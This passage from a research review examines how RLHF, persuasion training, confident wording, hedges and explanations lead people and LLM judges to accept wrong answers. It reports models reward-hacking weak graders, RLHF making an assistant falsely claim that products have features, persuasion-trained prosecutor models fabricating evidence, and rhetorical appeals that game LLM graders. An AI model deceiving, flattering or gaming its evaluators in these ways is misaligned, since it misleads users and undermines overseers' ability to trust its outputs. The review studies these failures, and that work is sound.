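Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't check the guess, so making its argument sound better was the obvious way to earn more reward.

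The programming setup had similar but less severe problems. A limit of 384 tokens cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions. The programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there.

For the reading task, they reran the general-reward experiment but gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. So with enough information, the same general kind of training mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

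This is strong evidence that the original setup was unusual, but the rerun covered only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed about eight A100 processors for three days. It also included no new human study. A model that is 72% accurate still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than before.

In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the run did not meet their definition of reward hacking. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it. Their definition is also too narrow to show how training affects graders. If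 the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, the arguments may well be getting more persuasive, and correctness hardly changed in Wen and colleagues' own results.

The original authors replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They described the study as a "model organism", meaning a model built with a problem so that researchers can study that problem. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without access to the story is like a reviewer who has no time to check a long article.

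That last comparison is only partly convincing, because the reward model had less information than the study's graders it stood in for, who could at least search the passage for three minutes. The paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission or the truncation.

It is therefore still unclear whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, and if so, by how much. Bugs in the training code may explain why the models wrote convincing wrong answers, but the critique doesn't undermine the measurements of how people judged them. Even with the full passage, graders accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong reading answers, compared with 41% to 47% before RLHF.

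### Training for satisfaction

Training that rewards a user's immediate satisfaction has caused similar problems in a simulated online marketplace. *RLHS* (2025) compares ordinary RLHF, which uses immediate ratings, with a variant that collects ratings after showing the likely outcome. In its human study, participants' satisfaction with the ordinary RLHF assistant fell sharply once they learned how their choices had turned out. Their immediate ratings of that assistant did not correlate significantly with how well it had served them (p = 0.47), but immediate ratings of the variant did. Final satisfaction was also higher with the variant (3.71 versus 2.65).

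In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training for approval, in this case RLHF, changes an assistant's claims. Shoppers asked for a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about that feature. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

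Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it gave each option to measure its beliefs. After RLHF, its claims to shoppers matched these beliefs much less closely, so it had not simply forgotten the facts. It also became more likely to confirm features that products really had (97.8%, up from 87.5%), so it had largely learned to say yes. An LLM judge classified the claims, and the experiment didn't measure whether people believed them.

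### Training for persuasion

Some researchers have rewarded models directly for persuasion. This goes further than ordinary RLHF, and most of these studies measure changes of opinion, not acceptance of wrong answers. But they do show whether accuracy suffers when a model is rewarded only for changing someone's mind.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British participants across three experiments. In one experiment, a reward model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Applied to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, this method moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised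 accuracy by 4.9 points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, so the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of including more information. The gain from the reward model was smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, averaging 0.6 points.

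Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no clear benefit from preference training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy material. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added 0.03. With about 167 people per group, the margin of error is around 0.2, so a modest effect is still possible. Even so, the results are the reverse of those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that a learned reward helped and imitation didn't.

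Fabrication rose much more steeply in an experiment without human evaluators. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward depended on how far that probability rose.

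After 100 training steps, the prosecutors raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10% to about 96% on average. They also fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one. The fabrication carried over to two settings outside the training data, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, along with some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also audited the transcripts for fabrications, so the persuasion scores and fabrication counts both depend on one model's judgement.

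Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own fabrications. They collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training, then asked each version of the model whether these same claims were true. Later versions wrongly accepted more of them, and all versions did worse when asked while acting as prosecutor. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been error rather than deliberate deception.

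Fabrications from later in training were also easier to spot. In Wen and colleagues' reading answers, by contrast, the invented evidence became more believable to people. A model trained against an LLM juror may learn to make claims that would not fool a human juror.

Training the prosecutor models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting false claims, but they still used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before. Directly penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models ended up much less persuasive than they did without the penalty.

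## Does confident or persuasive wording get wrong answers accepted?

RLHF changes many features of a model's answers at once, so studies of trained models can't show what confident wording does by itself. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone more directly, using hidden instructions that told five models to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. The models, all now very old, included Llama 2 13B Chat and Cohere's Command 52B.

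### Assertive text and missed errors

The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs. One group rated overall quality, another checked for specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of checks gave these rates of factual error:

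| Instruction | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive text, although the researchers found the most errors there. If both counts cover the same answers, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive text and at most 57% of those in cautious text. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates suggest that they spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers.

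The researchers' percentages represent only about 14 wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive group, 12 out of 59 with no instruction, and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group. The crowdworkers' shortfall was 17 points larger for assertive text than for cautious text, which is roughly two standard errors. It was only 6 points larger for assertive text than for ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

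Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. If models refused harder requests more often, excluding the refusals would also have left an easier set of requests.

Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though the researchers couldn't tell which influenced the other. An earlier part of the study suggests that a general impression can affect specific judgements. Annotators reported more factual errors in answers paired with the wrong question, even though they were supposed to judge the facts regardless of the question.

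### How people respond to hedges

Later experiments changed only one phrase in each answer. Most studied hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "possibly" that express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase.

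*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a more realistic task. The researchers had 404 Americans answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could follow links or search the web.

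First-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, but the AI the others used was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted equals people's error rate on the questions the AI got wrong.

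| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer not hedged | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. The hedge mostly made people stricter. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.29, while their threshold for accepting an answer (c) rose from −0.79 to −0.59. Impersonal hedges raised the threshold more, from −1.04 to −0.50, but also reduced d′ from 1.18 to 0.91.

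Because the hedges were random, their net benefit depended on how often the AI was wrong. By these figures, random first-person hedges would lower people's accuracy if more than about 74% of the AI's answers were right, and impersonal ones if more than about 57% were. People in the first-person group accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges, perhaps because the hedges made them warier in general. They were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25), which gives developers a reason to avoid hedging.

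Hedges that appear only on wrong answers should do better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared perfectly targeted hedges with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Only the perfectly targeted hedges improved discrimination between right and wrong turns. The model's own hedges appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong turns and from 87% to 49% on the correct ones. The differences were not significant with so few turns, but they illustrate how a badly placed hedge can reduce acceptance of correct answers.

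Adding words of certainty may matter less than leaving out words of doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, point out that people rely on plain statements even more than on ones that begin with an expression of certainty. In their own experiment, bilingual participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, so they had little else to go on when choosing whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, probably because hedging is more routine in Japanese.

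### Do hedges mark wrong answers?

Paying attention to hedges helps a reader only if models hedge more when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model 142 factual questions and recorded the hedges it used without being told to hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

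A hedge therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2, while the absence of one lowers them by only 15%. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, its hedged answers would be wrong about 20% of the time and its unhedged ones about 9%. A hedge is a useful warning, but its absence gives little reassurance, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Ranking answers by their chance of error using the models' wording gave an AUC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

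The models also hedged little more when they had to guess what a question meant. Sadi and colleagues asked each question a second time without the key detail, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% with the full question. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the full question, which was not a significant difference. Only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The system prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

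Different hedges could still convey different degrees of doubt. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models, including GPT-4o, were right when they used each phrase. Within one dataset, a phrase's accuracy on one set of questions predicted its accuracy on new ones with an average error of 8 points. Across datasets, the error was 18 points, and the ranking of phrases by reliability changed a great deal (a mean rank correlation of 0.21). Stronger models were more consistent. A user who learned how often "fairly certain" answers were right on medical questions would have to learn this again for law or arithmetic.

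Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each phrase a model uses to express uncertainty reflects a stable level of internal confidence. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling several more answers to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the confidence in individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better (0.08 and 0.12).

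Most of the 13 models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguish one hedge from another.

Expressions of certainty aren't very reliable either. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to state its confidence, 15% of the answers it gave with near-absolute certainty were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how assertive a model's explanations seemed to people and how certain the model was. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues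 used fine-tuning in 2025 to make models' hedges match their uncertainty better.

### How LLM judges treat hedges

A judge with a reference solution doesn't need to interpret a hedge, since it can compare the answer with the solution. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to test whether LLM judges ignore hedges in practice. They took 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and New Bing to trivia and search questions, and had GPT-4o add a hedge or an expression of certainty to each. People then corrected the wording. For GPT-4's answers, the judges' acceptance rates were:

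| Judge | Right answers: plain | Right: confident | Right: hedged | Wrong answers: plain | Wrong: confident | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
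| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers when the wording was confident than when it was plain, and GPT-4-turbo accepted practically the same share. Hedges made most judges stricter. They also made GPT-4o worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8), because it rejected many more right answers but only a few more wrong ones. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were so strong that a judge might reasonably read them as refusals to answer.

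Wording barely affected the accuracy of nine annotators who had the same reference solutions. They were 87.3% accurate on both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. This doesn't conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose participants had no reference solution and had good reason to take a hedge seriously.

Lee and colleagues also had the judges choose between a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were worded plainly, but 88.3% when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing. In a separate comparison judged by Llama-3-70B, hedges reduced GPT-4o's win rate against the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo from 58.6% to 22.8%. A leaderboard with such a judge would penalise a model for admitting doubt. All five judges are now old models, and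 the larger Llama model was much less affected than the smaller one.

### Flattery, pity and other appeals

Answers can also address the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used seven rhetorical techniques to add persuasive sentences to flawed solutions for 540 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They had 14 LLM judges score the solutions from 0 to 5 and published detailed results for four judges: Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The last column averages the published changes for each technique across the 24 combinations of these judges and benchmarks.

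| Technique | What the added sentence does | Cases where the score rose | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for the writer's effort to be repaid | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Tells the judge that its values fit the solution | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
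| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and admits limitations | 7 | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases where scores rose, so every technique appeared to work. Across all cases, flattery had almost no effect on scores, and appeals to pity or popularity slightly lowered them. GPT-4o gave the persuasive version a lower score in 28 of its 42 cases. Its scores fell on all six benchmarks, by 4.5% on average, when the persuasive version claimed that most people agreed.

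The successful techniques had small effects. A rise of 3.2% is about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, and the largest increase, by GPT-3.5-turbo, was about 0.3 points. The flawed solutions already averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 points without persuasion, which is a bigger problem. The main tests also left out correct solutions, so they can't show whether persuasion made the judges more lenient overall or less able to tell correct solutions from flawed ones.

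Some of these sentences make factual claims as well as changing the tone. An expert's check would be evidence in a solution's favour, so a judge that raises the score after reading that an expert checked it is trusting an unsupported claim rather than reacting to tone.

Combining techniques had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by an average of 7.8%, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% separately. When the same judge compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, a consistency appeal raised one side's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other side's win rate hardly changed, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins.

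Larger judges were not reliably more resistant. For example, scores rose in more cases for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B version. But all 14 judges date from April 2025 or earlier. The experiment also used fixed templates, so it may understate how much a writer could raise scores by adapting to the judge. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models against an LLM juror, and these models did adapt to it and became very persuasive, though partly by inventing evidence.

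## Do longer answers and explanations get wrong answers accepted?

Human graders often rate long answers highly, but long answers usually contain more information too, as they did in Wu and Aji's experiment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating length by having models write longer or shorter explanations for answers they had already given. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling whether it was right.

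### Length and confidence

In the length experiment, 179 Americans each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each one was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini trivia questions. All three models are now old. Each answer came with a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers varied how confident the text sounded separately from its length.

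Long explanations made people more confident in an answer than short ones, and short ones more than no explanation. But people's estimates of whether an answer was right had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing scores 0.5. The data favoured no difference between the two scores over a difference by about four to one. Extra length therefore seems to have raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

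Word count alone may not explain why longer explanations get wrong answers accepted, since they also give more reasons. A longer explanation can also weaken a hedge, as in one that began by saying the model was not completely sure and ended by saying the answer was indeed correct.

Participants also had little other information to rely on. The researchers told those judging trivia answers not to look anything up. Those answering the exam questions chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's option was right 39% of the time. Length might matter less to someone who knows the subject.

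Being able to check answers doesn't always help, though. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Participants could search the web and run code, and all of them tested at least part of one answer, but they still missed the errors in 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between expertise and missed errors.

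The study didn't vary the answers' length or explanations, and people's accounts of why they were fooled are weak evidence of the cause. In a larger sample of 517 ChatGPT answers, 52% contained errors and 77% were wordier than the human answers, so the programmers often saw answers that were both long and wrong.

### Trust in well-explained wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written to defend wrong answers. They had Llama 3.3 70B explain answers to exam questions in two to five sentences, and varied four features of the explanations:

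- **Reasoning:** for example an analogy, a step-by-step procedure or a plain statement.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or neither.
- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or empathetic.
- **Format:** plain text or text with visual emphasis.

The researchers discarded explanations that didn't fit their assigned style, contained hallucinations or were rated least trustworthy by an LLM judge. Each of 205 participants then saw 40 questions in random order, 10 with a right answer and 30 with a wrong one. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

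People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a significant difference. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so a large difference is unlikely.

This result is less striking than it looks, because people gave their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised an error would probably have cited their own knowledge instead, which would have removed that case from the comparison. Among people who did cite their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher. That is still a small gap, and it varied a great deal with the question:

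| Questions | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard | about 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they can't verify the answer. How the explanations were selected could also have contributed, if discarding the least trustworthy ones mostly removed weak arguments for wrong answers.

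In nearly every subject, explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust than those with no outside evidence. In mathematics, equations and proofs earned about as much trust as citations. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or empathy, especially in technical subjects. The researchers conclude that the most dangerous explanations resemble expert communication.

The ranking of particular combinations is much less reliable. The four features give 126 combinations, so each received only about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones. With the most persuasive combination, trust in wrong answers was 0.91 points higher than trust in right ones. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, the standard error on that gap would be around 0.5, and the largest of 126 gaps could easily be due to chance. All ten of the least persuasive combinations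 used equations or proofs, but so did half of the ten most persuasive.

Younger and less educated participants distinguished less between right and wrong answers. The gap in trust was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those over 64, although few participants were that old. It was 0.19 for people without a degree and between 0.5 and 0.6 for graduates. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 during the session, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

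Every wrong answer in the study came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much trust the explanations added. The explanations for right and wrong answers may also have differed in more than correctness. Finally, trust was self-reported. Participants didn't have to accept or reject an answer, and they lost nothing by trusting a wrong one.

### What an explanation adds to a bare verdict

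*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI verdicts with and without explanations. The 589 participants rated how true a statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false". Another also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a very old model. The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and showed participants only the most relevant and least repetitive.

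For news headlines, a wrong label alone shifted belief by 0.71 points towards accepting false headlines and by 1.72 points towards rejecting true ones. Adding a wrong explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Explanations therefore made wrong labels more persuasive, but the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift in both cases.

Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than right ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth. Someone who has rated a true headline 4.5 can raise that rating by only half a point if the AI agrees, but can lower it by 3.5 points if the AI disagrees.

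Participants who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by wrong labels. But the extra effect of an explanation didn't vary significantly with their trust in AI or with their scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question their first intuition.

### Showing an LLM judge the reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and a developer can show that reasoning to an LLM judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this helps the judge. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% of them right. Ten LLM judges then assessed its answers with and without seeing its reasoning.

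When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong ones can sometimes use it to find errors.

Their figures need converting before they can test this. The paper reports "overconfidence", the number of wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers. Only 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that accepted every one of them would score 76.8%. Dividing by 0.768 gives the false positive rate. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, this is 65.8/76.8, or 85.7%. The hit rate follows in the same way from the share of right answers rejected. For six of the judges, the results are:

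| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | d′, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% → 85.7% | 84.5% → 95.7% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.1% → 74.5% | 94.0% → 94.0% | 1.35 → 0.89 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19.3% → 57.0% | 75.0% → 85.3% | 1.54 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% → 28.6% | 88.8% → 82.8% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
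| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% → 23.4% | 91.4% → 75.0% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% → 7.6% | 90.5% → 56.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

Seeing the reasoning made some judges more lenient and others stricter, with no sign that it helped any of them tell right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′), as calculated here, fell for all ten judges, although most of the individual falls are within sampling error. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning, but most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by becoming stricter. With the reasoning, Claude rejected 44% of the right answers.

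The instructions may partly explain Claude's strictness. Judges had to say "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and Tu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as a rejection. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often includes phrases of doubt, such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958." A judge could reasonably become less certain after reading this, even without finding an error.

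Some reasoning misled even strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, showing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 17% to 87% and Claude's from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is more plausible and better structured, but they didn't test this. If they are right, judges may become more likely to accept wrong answers as the models that write them improve.

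On easy questions, where most answers are right, a judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When it acted as a judge, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted almost every right answer. But it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

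To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted four irrelevant statements into the reasoning behind answers to Natural Questions. In one version the statements were true, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. In others, some or all of them were false. The researchers treat the true statements as a test of fluency, because they interrupt the argument, and the false ones as a test of factuality. The share of answers accepted, right and wrong together, was:

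| Statements added at the start | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 48.6% | 97.2% |
| Four true | 61.0% | 18.4% | 92.8% |
| One false, three true | 58.8% | 13.4% | 95.0% |
| All replaced by the false version | 47.6% | 23.4% | 95.2% |

Interrupting the reasoning had a large effect on two of these judges, and making the statements false had a smaller and less consistent effect. The same true statements had less effect when they came at the end of the reasoning, where Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%. Random facts about the Earth's orbit may also suggest that the model has malfunctioned, so this is a rather crude test of fluency. The rates combine right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the judges caught more errors or just rejected more answers of both kinds.

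### Extra text or specific support?

The experiments so far don't rule out that a judge becomes more lenient whenever an answer comes with more text. Cai and colleagues tested this in their study of multimodal judges, where plausible explanations had shifted the criterion towards acceptance without a clear change in sensitivity. They added two controls, a generic explanation with nothing specific to the question and a detailed explanation taken from a different question.

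Neither control made the judges more lenient. The generic text moved the average criterion 0.08 towards rejection. The borrowed explanation moved it 0.95 in the same direction and made all 14 judges stricter. An explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to persuade these judges, so length alone is unlikely to have caused the shift.

Persuasive language didn't seem to matter either. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and had three models, two of which also served as judges, rate how rhetorical each explanation was. The ratings didn't correlate with how much the explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers. When the writer of the explanation could see the picture, threats lowered the rate by 15.2 percentage points and a technique based on dense information by 14.4.

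When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of those they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, compared with 10% when the answers came with the generic text. The effect was larger in the open-weight judges, which had at most 32 billion parameters. Their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average, while the rates of four of the six proprietary judges fell by 4 to 13 points.

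Persuasive explanations misled the judges even on questions they could usually answer correctly. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers had no explanation, but 77% when they had a persuasive one.

It isn't clear why sensitivity fell in Tu and colleagues' data but held steady in Cai and colleagues' data. One difference is that Cai and colleagues' judges always had the picture, so they could check the explanation against it. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank images, sensitivity fell in 40 of 44 comparisons.

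### When an explanation helps with checking

An explanation helps an evaluator check an answer when it contains a claim the evaluator can test against something else, such as a picture, a calculation or their own knowledge. Otherwise, the evaluator can only judge whether the explanation is coherent, and a wrong answer can have a coherent explanation. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but not on hard ones.

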